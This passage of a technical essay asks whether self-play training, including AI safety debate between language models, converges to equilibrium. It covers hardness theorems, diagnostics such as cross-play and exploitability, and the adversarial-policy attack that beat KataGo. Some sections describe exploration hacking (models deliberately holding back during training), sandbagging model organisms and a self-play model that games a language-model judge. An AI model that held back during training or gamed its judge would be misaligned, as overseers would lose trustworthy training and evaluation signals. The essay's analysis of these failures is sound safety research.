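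The proof extends the linearity argument. If one player could raise the payoff by switching to some action, all the interchangeable players could instead shift a small probability $\delta$ to that action. With two players and $\delta = 0.001$, the chance that exactly one of them switches is about 0.002, and the chance that both do is 0.000001. If $\delta$ is small enough, the benefit of a single switch outweighs any harm from a double one, so the shared policy was not a local optimum.

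Emmons and colleagues illustrate the limits of this result with two self-driving taxis and two groups of people, one going home and the other going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If both must use the same policy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on that alone, because while its partner tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whichever group it serves. If both change their policies, they can earn 2 by serving different groups. So "global" in the paper's title covers any change of policy by one player, but not changes by several players at once.

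In *Fictitious Cross-Play* (2023), Xu, Liang and colleagues use the words the other way round. They call a point a local equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and a global one if no team can gain by changing its players' strategies together. Their counterexample has two opposing teams, here of ten players each, and every player chooses 0 or 1. If each team has at least one player who chooses 1, the team with more 1s wins by the difference. A team of all 0s earns 1 point against a team of all 1s. Against any other team, it earns 0.01 points for each opponent who chose 1.

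When everyone plays 1, a single player who switches to 0 loses its team a point. If nine switch, the team loses nine points, but if all ten switch, it gains a point. The only team equilibrium is for everyone to play 0, but players who learn separately have no incentive to switch. Xu and colleagues prove that many standard self-play methods fail to reach this equilibrium if the chance that any given player's teammates all play 0 starts below a threshold, which is about 0.077 in this game. If every player starts by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability, that chance is 1 in 512. The probability that a random starting point avoids this failure shrinks exponentially as teams grow.

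The same thing happened in a simulated battle between teams of three on a grid. Agents trained by plain self-play stayed at the edge of the map and attacked in the enemy's direction without approaching, because an agent advancing alone would have faced three opponents. Attacking together would have beaten this defence. Xu and colleagues' method trains a second set of policies to exploit frozen copies of the main policy, then adds these policies to the main policy's opponents. It cut the estimated exploitability from 28.7 to 10.6, averaged over three runs. Both estimates come from trained opponents and may be too low.

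The two papers are consistent. The all-1s outcome satisfies the conclusion of Emmons and colleagues' theorem because no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but it is still bad for the team.

Debate has no teams, but one debater making several choices can be in the same position. The debater whose opening lowers its score without a good follow-up is like a team in which one member opens, the other follows up, and neither can improve until the other does. A developer also can't apply Emmons and colleagues' theorem by giving both debaters the same weights. Two copies of any policy average zero against each other in a symmetric zero-sum game, so every policy is a local optimum of their common score.

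Random restarts help in small cooperative games. Emmons and colleagues generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, and ran two learning methods ten times each from different starting points. In the harder settings, a single run found the best known symmetric solution as little as 24% of the time. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. These games are tiny, and it is obvious which run did best because all players share the same payoff. Zero-sum self-play has no shared payoff for comparing runs.

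### The general problem is hard

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives strong reasons to doubt that a better algorithm could find global equilibria without special structure. Its simplest example is $f(x,y) = (x-y)^2$, where both players choose a number between 0 and 1. The minimiser tries to match the maximiser, and the maximiser tries to be as far away as possible, so no fixed pair of numbers is an equilibrium. If the maximiser may toss a coin to choose between 0 and 1, an equilibrium exists, with the minimiser at one half. But a single network has only one setting of its weights, so it cannot randomise between two settings.

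They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game of this general kind has even an approximate global equilibrium. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P is not equal to NP, and if they are right, no algorithm can decide this efficiently for every game.

They then weaken the requirement. In their definition, a pair $(x,y)$ is an approximate local equilibrium if neither player can gain as much as $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. Such a pair always exists when $\delta$ is small enough relative to $\varepsilon$ and the curvature of the payoff. The definition can be very loose. In the game $(x-y)^2$, the pair $x = y = 0.5$ qualifies with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.07$, because the maximiser gains only about 0.005 by moving that far. Yet the maximiser is at its worst possible point and would gain 0.25 by moving to either end.

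Finding a pair that meets even this weak standard is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. Such a problem is like looking for the end of a path in an enormous one-way network, where every junction has at most one way in and one way out. A path that has a beginning must also have an end, but following it there could take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is one of the hardest problems in this class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

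Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis also prove a companion result that does not depend on any unproved assumption about complexity classes. It applies to algorithms that learn about the payoff only by evaluating it and its slopes at points they choose, which is roughly how gradient training works. The number of evaluations such an algorithm needs to find an approximate local equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For a single model minimising a loss, the number needed to find an approximate local minimum is only proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, because each step lowers the loss by a guaranteed amount.

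These proofs relied on coupled constraints, which let one player's choice limit what the other may choose, so they did not cover self-play between two networks with separate weights. Coupling can make even games with simple payoffs hard to solve. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness for payoffs that are linear in each player's choice, when the players face different constraints. Without coupling, linear programming solves matrix games, which have payoffs of the same form, in polynomial time.

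*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed the gap by proving that finding a local solution is PPAD-hard even when each player independently chooses numbers between 0 and 1. Earlier proofs of this type made one player imitate the other, which is awkward in a zero-sum game because the imitated player gains by moving away. The new construction allows the imitation to fail, and yields the answer to some PPAD-hard problem whether it succeeds or fails.

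Within months, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) extended the hardness to two dimensions, for CLS, a class inside PPAD. With so few variables, the problem can be hard only at very high precision, since a computer could otherwise check a grid of points. The paper also describes other work from 2026 that proves an exponential lower bound on the number of evaluations without coupled constraints, and PPAD-hardness even for quadratic payoffs.

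All these theorems are about the worst case, so a particular debate run could still succeed, just as airlines make timetables even though scheduling is NP-hard. But under the standard assumptions, the theorems rule out the argument that a training method is good enough to find equilibria in every game. A developer has to show that debate between language models has some structure that makes equilibria easier to find.

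### Strategies that training never tries

The positive results above depend on some form of exploration. The linearity proof and Emmons and colleagues' proof both require that the player can shift some probability to any better strategy. Emmons and colleagues point out that their proof does not carry over directly to policies such as bell curves, which cannot move a little probability onto a single action. The result for stochastic games requires a finite $C$ and some random play.

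The slow learning of nearly deterministic policies, mentioned earlier, affects language models because they choose tokens through a softmax, which turns a raw score for each option into a probability. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability of move $a$ and $Q(a)$ its average payoff, the slope of the expected payoff $u$ with respect to that move's score is

$$\pi(a)\,\big(Q(a) - u\big).$$

Suppose a policy usually draws and plays a winning move with probability 0.0001. Switching to the winning move would gain 1 point. If the policy is a table of probabilities, training can shift probability directly to that move, and the expected score rises with a slope of about 1. If the probabilities come from a softmax, the slope with respect to its inputs is about 0.0001. A developer who accepts slopes below 0.001 as a sign of convergence would therefore accept this policy, even though it is far from a best response.

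That calculation assumes exact slopes. Real training has to sample the move first, and a batch of 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of not containing it.

Strategies made of many tokens can easily be rarer. An argument of 20 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in a million. If a run has 400 updates with 128 debates each, that makes 51,200 debates, and the chance that the argument appears even once is

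$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{51{,}200} \approx 0.05.$$

Reaching a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about three million debates. One appearance would also not be enough, because with a learning rate of 0.1 and a 1-point advantage averaged over the batch, it would raise the probability of a softmax choice by less than 0.1%.

Adding random actions, as in the theorem for stochastic games, works badly for text. Twenty random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 will essentially never form a good argument, and a few random tokens can spoil one. Pretraining is a better source of variety because it makes a language model far more likely to produce sensible arguments than random strings. The model also uses the same weights for every question, so an approach it learns on one question may become more likely on another. Both advantages depend on the winning strategy resembling something the model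 already does. A strategy that works only when the opening and the follow-up both change can stay rare even if each part is familiar to the model.

In the cases so far, training misses a strategy because the model happens to sample it rarely. A 2026 study found that language models can also influence their own exploration during training. If a model deliberately avoids a strategy, collecting more samples from the same model may not fix the problem.

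### The proposed exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues suggest six early ideas for showing that debate training has not missed much better strategies. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda in *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists versions of four of them as problems for researchers to work on.

The easiest test to try is best-of-$n$ sampling. The developer takes a trusted model, draws many answers to the same question and keeps the best. If that answer scores much higher than the model in training does, the model in training is missing a strategy it should be able to find. This conclusion is sound if the developer checks the winning answer on fresh debates, since the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Failing to find a better answer is much weaker evidence that none exists. With 1,000 samples, there is about a 10% chance of finding a strategy that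 the trusted model produces with probability one in 10,000, and a 0.1% chance if the probability is one in a million. If the developer trusts the model because it is less capable, sampling from it also won't find strategies that only the stronger model could devise.

Sampling at this scale takes a lot of compute, so a related idea is to train a separate model to predict how much further exploration would gain. UK AISI describes such a predictor as a way to spread the compute needed for best-of-$n$ estimates over many cases. The developer could test it on old checkpoints by having it predict improvements that training later found. But a guarantee has to cover strategies that neither training nor sampling has ever produced, and the predictor's record on known improvements is a poor guide to these because its training data contains only improvements that somebody found.

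Two of the proposals would examine the network's internals. One uses formal heuristic explanations, which are structured arguments, short of proof, for why a network behaves as it does. Such an explanation might distinguish a model that stopped improving because no better strategy exists from one that stopped because training never explored the better strategies. This is the distinction that matters here, but the proposal is the furthest of the six from being usable. Explaining one debater's weights would not be enough, because the reward for an untried argument depends on how the opponent and the judge would respond.

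The other approach uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a network's loss behaves around the weights that training reaches. The developer would look for extra training data with an unusually large effect on the reward. This could expose a strategy that the model knows but rarely uses, since a few examples of it would change the model's behaviour a great deal. The approach is less suited to finding a distant minimum. In the double well, the curvature is 7.1 at the wrong minimum and 8.9 at the right one, and the second value cannot be inferred from the first. *Learning Theory*, part of UK AISI's agenda, lists as an open question whether learning theory can tell that models are stuck at a local minimum.

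Buhl and colleagues also propose experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, in this case by holding back during exploration. If a method of forcing exploration reliably stops this behaviour in these models, a developer could argue that it would also do so in the real one. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the trained behaviour resembles what would arise without deliberate training. The argument also does not cover honest mistakes, because a method that stops models from holding back does not move weights out of a local minimum they reached by chance.

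The last proposal comes closest to the definition of an equilibrium. The developer freezes one debater, Alice, and continues to train the other, Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall much, Buhl and colleagues count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

As stated, the test checks the wrong player, because it measures whether Bob could improve against Alice and gives little evidence of whether Alice could improve against Bob. In the double well, let Alice be the minimiser at $x = 0.960$ and Bob the maximiser at $y = 0$. Bob gains nothing from further training, so Alice passes the test even though she could gain 0.60. The test does not have this flaw in a symmetric game, where the value is zero, so Alice is already playing an equilibrium policy if no opponent can push her below zero. Prover-estimator debate is not symmetric, so the developer would have to run the test in both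 directions.

Even then, the result is only as reliable as the search. If Bob continues training from his current weights, he may stay stuck at the same equilibrium. In Xu and colleagues' matrix games, new policies that started from earlier ones fell into the same local equilibria as plain self-play, and only policies trained from scratch escaped. Training a language model from scratch would throw away the pretraining that makes it a capable debater, so the practical choice is to start from an earlier checkpoint or a different model. If Bob and Alice share weights, Bob may also hold back for the same reasons she does.

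Of the six, best-of-$n$ sampling and the two-way version of this last test can prove that the policies were not at a global equilibrium, by finding a large gain that survives checking. If no such gain is found, none of the six can yet give a bound as small as the honesty theorem requires. A bound might instead come from theory, and UK AISI also asks whether there is a critical learning rate at which debate training is certain to converge to an honest equilibrium. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich have a partial answer for tabular games, but it uses two learning rates instead of one and does not address honesty. The question is still open for language models.

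## What training curves and other measurements can show

No theorem covers self-play between large networks, so a developer has to judge from measurements whether a run has reached an equilibrium. The reward curve is the weakest evidence because it looks much the same whether a run is at equilibrium or stuck. Exploitability is the strongest because it is zero only at a global equilibrium. None of these measurements establishes that the equilibrium is the one the designers intended.

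### Reward and loss curves

A reward curve plots a player's average reward over recent games. In a zero-sum game the two players' curves are mirror images, so a rise in one shows only that this player is gaining on the other. A curve that is still trending shows that play has not settled, but a flat curve rules out very little.

In the earlier game $f(x,y) = xy$, with very small steps from $(1,0)$, the weights follow $x = \cos t$ and $y = \sin t$, and the payoff is $\tfrac12 \sin 2t$. The payoff swings between −0.5 and 0.5 twice per lap, so cycling would appear as a regular wave. But developers usually smooth reward curves because they are noisy, and averaging over half a lap removes the wave completely. If both players have collapsed to always playing rock, the curve is flat even without smoothing.

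Loss curves are hard to interpret because the target changes as the opponent changes. AlphaZero's loss, for example, falls when the network gets better at predicting its own games, which can happen because the play has become repetitive.

Reward may rise without any progress toward what the designers want. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a language model trained by self-play on school mathematics problems, with a language model as judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

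### Self-play win rate

Identical players average a score of zero in a symmetric zero-sum game, so a model's win rate against itself averages 50% throughout training, whether the model is improving, cycling or stuck. A persistent deviation from 50% would suggest a bug, or an advantage for one seat that the developer did not average out.

If the two roles differ, the win rate can change during training, but a steady rate could mean either that neither player is improving or that both are improving equally. Suppose player 1 wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)})$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the players' skills. If both skills rise by 3, the win rate doesn't change. But if the players started with equal skill, each would now beat the other's old version about 95% of the time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* for not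 judging the progress of debate training by self-play win rate alone.

### Gradient size

The gradient $g$ of a player's payoff with respect to its own weights measures how much the player could gain from a small change to those weights. The best step of length $\delta$ gains about $\delta\lVert g\rVert$. Cycling is visible in the gradient even when it isn't visible in the reward curve. In the game with payoff $xy$, the two players' combined gradient has a length equal to their distance from the equilibrium, so it doesn't shrink as they circle.

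A gradient clearly different from zero rules out a local equilibrium, unless the weights are at the edge of an allowed range. A gradient near zero is inconclusive, because the gradient is also zero at stable points where one player could still gain by changing its policy, and it is tiny when a policy almost never plays the winning move.

The figure that training software logs also contains noise. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each sampled game still pushes the policy towards whichever move won, and only the average push is zero. The logged gradient therefore stays well above zero at an exact equilibrium. A developer can remove this effect by computing gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ on two independent batches, with the weights unchanged, and multiplying them together:

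$$\mathbb{E}[g_1 \cdot g_2] = \lVert g\rVert^2.$$

The noise in the two batches is unrelated, so it averages out over many such pairs. When one network plays both roles, the developer should also measure each role's gradient separately, because the two gradients can cancel when added together.

### Ratings against earlier checkpoints

Matches against old checkpoints bring in an opponent that isn't changing. The usual summary is an Elo rating, which gives each player a number $r$ and predicts that

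$$\Pr[i \text{ beats } j] = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of games. In general, a player who wins a share $p$ of games is ahead by $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ points.

Consider three checkpoints, A, B and C, where B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each 70% of the time.

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
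| A | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Suppose training goes from A to B to C and back to A, with each checkpoint beating the previous one 70% of the time, and the developer rates each checkpoint only against the one before. Each step adds $400\log_{10}(0.7/0.3) \approx 147$ Elo points, so after three steps the final model is rated 442 points above the first. That lead predicts that the final model will beat the first 93% of the time, but they are the same model. AlphaGo Zero's rule, which promoted a new version if it won more than 55% of its games against the current best, would have accepted every step.

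Fitting all the ratings together avoids this mistake. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes the calculation, which chooses the ratings that make the whole batch of results most probable. If each pair of checkpoints has played equally often, A, B and C get the same rating. This removes the false climb, but the curve is now flat, as it would be at an equilibrium. Only the errors of the fit reveal the cycle, because equal ratings predict a 50% win rate in every pairing, while the stronger checkpoint in each actually wins 70%. A developer who publishes a rating curve should publish those errors with it.

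A player's average score also depends on the choice of opponents. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) shows that in a variant of rock-paper-scissors, a simple average over opponents ranks scissors first if most of the pool plays something close to paper. If a training run saved many checkpoints during a paper phase, a later scissors phase would look like progress. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes a version of Elo with extra dimensions that can represent cycles, and also Nash averaging, which scores each player against an equilibrium mix of the pool. In the example, this mix is one third of each checkpoint, and all three score 50% against it.

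The choice of training opponents may also cause a plateau. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play simulated badminton, at first mainly against recent versions of themselves. Performance tended to level off after about 3 million steps. Ding suspected that the agents had overfitted to a narrow style, and gave them a wider mix of past opponents for the next 3 million steps.

A policy with a high Elo rating can still be exploitable. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policies with the highest Elo ratings from each training method all lost more than half their games to an opponent trained specifically against them.

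### Cross-play tables

A cross-play table shows the individual results that a rating averages together. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run and plays each one against all the others. If training is making progress, later checkpoints beat earlier ones, usually by a wider margin the further apart they are. If training is cycling, a checkpoint beats its recent predecessors but loses to some older ones, which produces stripes in the table. If training has settled or is stuck, the recent checkpoints score about evenly against each other.

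Thirty checkpoints make 435 pairs, so playing 200 games per pair takes 87,000 games. Even then, each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If all the checkpoints were equally good, about 22 of the 435 pairs would still appear to differ. Ding's table, with 200 rallies in each cell, has patches that suggest some badminton styles beat others in a circle. These patches are better evidence than any single cell, because chance rarely shifts neighbouring cells in the same direction.

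When the roles differ, the table has one player's checkpoints along the top and the other's down the side. Kenton and colleagues put the model that proposes answers, Alice, in the columns and the critic, Bob, in the rows. Alice is still improving if Alice's win rate rises along a row, where Bob is fixed, and Bob is still improving if it falls down a column, where Alice is fixed. They compared each checkpoint with opponents from 5% of training earlier and later, and saw no clear cycling.

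A band this narrow takes little compute and shows whether play is still changing, but it is less good at distinguishing progress from cycling. In the three-checkpoint example, matches between neighbouring checkpoints show steady improvement, and only a match between A and C reveals the cycle. A cycle that took exactly 5% of training would look like no change. Some matches between distant checkpoints would detect the slow cycles, and a few extra checkpoints at irregular intervals would detect the fast ones.

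Cross-play also gives a lower bound on exploitability, since every checkpoint is a possible exploiter of the others. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, B earns 0.4 per game against A, so two copies of A have an exploitability of at least 0.8, summed over both players. But if no checkpoint ever found the winning strategy, this lower bound is zero. A run that stays in the wrong valley of the double well throughout produces a cross-play table with no sign of the problem.

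### Agreement between random seeds

Repeating a run with a different random seed can show whether the result depended on the seed. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the same algorithm with the same settings can produce very different strategies from different seeds, such as different conventions for making offers in a negotiation game.

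In a two-player zero-sum game, different strategies are compatible with equilibrium, but different scores are not. Let $v$ be the value of the game, and suppose that runs $i$ and $j$ each ended with an exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$. Player 1 from run $i$ then earns at least $v - \varepsilon$ against anybody, and player 2 from run $j$ concedes at most $v + \varepsilon$ to anybody. If the two meet,

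$$v - \varepsilon \;\le\; u_1(\pi_1^{i}, \pi_2^{j}) \;\le\; v + \varepsilon.$$

A single result outside this range, by more than sampling error can explain, proves that at least one of the runs was further than $\varepsilon$ from equilibrium. Results can fall inside the range even when every run is far from equilibrium. For example, if every run collapsed to always playing rock, every match between them would be a draw, even though always playing paper would beat them all.

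*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a table of this kind for games in which rewards are never negative and need not add to a constant. It compares the average joint reward of players who trained together with that of players from different runs. In one simple game the figures were 30.44 and 20.03, so a player could expect to lose 34% of its reward when paired with a player from another run. That percentage is meaningless in a symmetric zero-sum game because players who trained together average zero, so the developer has to look at the scores themselves.

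Whether training succeeds at all can also depend on the random seed. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that several configurations of a double oracle method reached an equilibrium of a small board game on some seeds and not on others. Good results from several runs are therefore weak evidence about another run, so developers should test the one they will deploy.

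### Exact exploitability

In a small enough game, a computer can find an exact best response by fixing one player's policy and working backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the other player's decisions, it picks the action with the highest average payoff, weighting the situations that player can't tell apart by how likely the fixed policy and chance make them. Doing this for both players gives the exploitability.

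The exploitability calculation covers every legal action, including those that training never tried, so it can't get stuck the way a learner can. It also distinguishes outcomes that look alike in every weaker measurement. Exploitability stays high or goes up and down if training is cycling, and is flat but above zero if training is stuck at a poor solution.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games with hidden information. The largest has 27 million information states, meaning distinct things a player might know when choosing an action. The standard software ran out of memory on all five. Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability across 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. Preliminary experiments suggested that every method would have kept improving with more training, so reaching the end of a training budget is not a sign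 of convergence either.

Their results also show that the score between two players is a poor measure of how exploitable they are. In a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves, 512 rounds of fictitious play gave a game value of 0.543, close to the true value of about 0.550. But the resulting policies had an exploitability of 0.29, compared with 0.0004 for the best method they tried.

Even a match against a near-perfect opponent can understate an agent's exploitability. *Approximate exploitability* describes an agent for the tiny card game Leduc poker that lost 0.72 points per game to a policy very close to equilibrium. Its exploitability was 4.78, or about 2.4 points per seat. The match loss was smaller because an equilibrium policy limits its own worst-case losses and isn't tailored to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

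Exploitability is less informative in chess because it doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong program that loses to one brilliant line of play scores as badly as one that always resigns. For such games, *Approximate exploitability* suggests also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

### Lower bounds from a trained opponent

Nobody can compute a best response in Go or in debate between language models. A developer can only get a lower bound on the best response's average winnings, by measuring what an actual opponent wins on average. How close the bound is to the true value depends on how that opponent chooses its moves and how much computation it gets.

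Local best response, a method for poker from Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, needs no training. It requires access to the frozen program's strategy, and it plays as follows:

1. It keeps a probability for each hand the program might hold, and updates these whenever the program acts.
2. For each bet it might make, it works out how often the program would fold.
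3. It assumes that after this bet nobody will bet again, and picks the action with the highest expected profit.

A bet of $a$ chips into a pot of $P$, with nothing to match, is worth

$$F P + (1-F)\big(w(P+a) - (1-w)a\big),$$

where $F$ is the chance that the program folds and $w$ the chance of winning if it doesn't. If $P = a = 100$, $F = 0.4$ and $w = 0.5$, the bet is worth 70 chips. If simply checking would win 60% of the time, it is worth 60, so the method bets.

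Lisý and Bowling tested the method on a program whose strategy covered only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. In rounds where its choices were restricted, the method always checked or called. The table gives the method's winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet).

| Actions available to local best response | Rounds in which it chose freely | Winnings |
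|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | −424 |
| The program's own four actions | Last two | −536 |
| Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | All four | 1,607 |
| Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | Last two | 2,403 |

The program was the same in every row. A full best response using only the program's four actions wins 90, so the −536 came from the method's poor play. A lower bound below zero is uninformative in a game whose value is zero. The method won large amounts by using bet sizes the program had not prepared for. It also did worse when it could choose in all four rounds, because it bet too much too early.

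*Approximate exploitability* replaces local best response's fixed assumption about future betting with search and a neural network that learns from play. On simple poker strategies whose exploitability is known, neither method was consistently better. Against a player that always calls, local best response found 99% of the exploitability and the learned opponent found 69%. Against a player that acts at random, local best response found 65% and the learned opponent found 99%. Because the highest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound, a developer can run different kinds of opponent, choose the one with the highest result, and measure it again on fresh games.

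Learning an opponent takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long as computing the exact answer. In chess and Go it took a day on 68 of Google's specialised AI chips.

Training a new opponent against a frozen policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's strength. One experiment trained opponents against successive checkpoints of a chess program. They learned to beat the checkpoint from 50,000 updates but none from 100,000 or later. The program was still far from perfect, since it could not beat the standard chess engine Stockfish at its stronger settings. The paper's explanation is that the opponents trained against the later checkpoints began with random weights and never won a game, so they had nothing to learn from. A developer who plotted the opponents' wins as a measure of exploitability would have seen it drop to zero between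 the two checkpoints.

### Freezing one player and training the other

A developer can test a finished run by freezing each player in turn and training a new opponent against it. The sum of the two new opponents' average payoffs is a lower bound on exploitability. In a symmetric game, training an opponent against one player is enough. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) tested agents on symmetric video games this way, so an opponent's average score directly measured the agent's weakness.

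If the new player starts from the current weights and takes small steps, the test is mainly for a local equilibrium, like the test that the six GANs failed. Looking for distant strategies requires a different starting point.

The length of the test also matters. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a language model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model, in a game of dividing items. The learner did badly at first and began to exploit the frozen model only after about 50 training steps, but its lead then kept growing. A test of 30 steps would have found no weakness. Cooperation can benefit both players in this game, so a gain for the learner need not be a loss for its opponent, but test length matters in zero-sum games too.

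Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, show how to report such a test. They trained an agent to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, using the regularised Nash dynamics described earlier. At a series of checkpoints in the three-player version, they froze two copies of the agent and trained a new opponent against them for a million steps, separately for each seat. The new opponent's winnings fell from about 1 unit per round against an early checkpoint to about 0.25 against later ones.

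The early result shows that the opponent can find a weakness when there is one. Without that check, a low score could simply mean that the method doesn't work, as in the chess experiment. Dewey and colleagues also made the opponent's network four times as wide, and it won no more than before. They still call the result a lower bound. A wider network with the same learning algorithm may overlook the same strategies. The opponent's winnings levelled off at 0.25, not at zero, so the agent's curve had flattened while an opponent could still profit.

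### What a sound convergence report would contain

A developer who claims that a run has converged should say whether the claim covers the last checkpoint or an average policy, and when they decided to stop. Someone who watches a noisy curve and stops at the first flat stretch will often have chosen one that arose by chance. It is safer to set the stopping rule in advance, then train for a while longer and check that play stays the same. The developer should also report the learning rate, because a rate close to zero flattens every curve.

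The report should then give:

- each role's gradient size, with the noise removed;
- a cross-play table that includes distant checkpoints and other seeds, with the number of games in each cell;
- the winnings of new opponents trained against each frozen role, from several starting points and with more than one algorithm;
- how those winnings changed with training time, so that a reader can see whether they were still rising when the test ended;
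- the same test on a policy with a known weakness, either an early checkpoint or a copy in which the developer has planted one.

A report on tests for equilibrium should state the smallest gain from switching policies that the tests could have detected, and the largest gain that the safety argument allows. If payoffs typically vary by about 1 point from game to game, 10,000 games measure an average to within about 0.02. The worked example for prover-estimator debate allowed a gain of only 0.00004, and measuring to that precision would take about 2.5 billion debates. Comparing policies on the same questions would reduce the variation, but even if the typical variation fell to 0.1 points, the measurement would take 25 million debates. Those debates would measure only one opponent's gain, and somebody would first have to find the right opponent. At that tolerance, tests can show that debate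 training has missed the equilibrium, but a claim that it has reached the equilibrium would have to rest partly on theory, or on an honesty theorem that tolerates larger errors.

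## Converged game-playing systems tested by new opponents

Self-play should be most likely to end near an equilibrium in a game like Go, where designers want only strong play from the equilibrium and neither player has hidden information, so good play need not be random. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. By 2022 its training had used more than 15,000 GPU days (days of computing on one V100, a data-centre chip), and it was far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used about 14% as much computation to train an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

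### How the attack worked

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a new network, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could place stones or pass, like any player. It could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.

The adversary started with random weights. In the chess experiment described earlier, opponents that started this way never won a game and so learned nothing. Wang and colleagues avoided this by first training the adversary against an old, weak checkpoint of KataGo. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger checkpoint or gave KataGo more search. The adversary's network also learned to predict other features of the game, such as which player would own each point on the board,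 so it could learn even from games it lost.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are hopeless. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed as if it had already won, the adversary also passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

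Repeating the attack against the patched version of KataGo produced a different adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The table gives this second adversary's results. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Each visit adds one position to the tree of continuations a program examines before it moves.

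| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, and with 10 million it needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates could be off by more than 10 percentage points because they come from only 50 games each.

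If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits is worth an average of 0.946 points per game. Assuming the adversary played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability, summed over both colours, was at least 1.89 out of a possible 2.

### Why amateurs beat the adversary

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It trained only against KataGo, so it only needed to learn the moves that set up KataGo's mistake. A player who sees that the ring of stones is in danger can defend it, and the adversary has few other ways to win.

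Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this pattern. A new program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would also have shown that KataGo was exploitable, but not that it had a specific blind spot. The result counts against an earlier theory that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. The theory may still hold among programs that play ordinary Go well, which is a reason not to trust ratings based only on matches between such programs.

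Other Go programs share the weakness. Without retraining, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Humans can use the attack too. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without computer help. He even won when the bot started with nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

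### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of self-play games (one in 1,250) from positions where the ring attack was under way, the same remedy as in the debate example with the unfamiliar opening. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about half as long as the original run, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still using a slightly different form of the ring.

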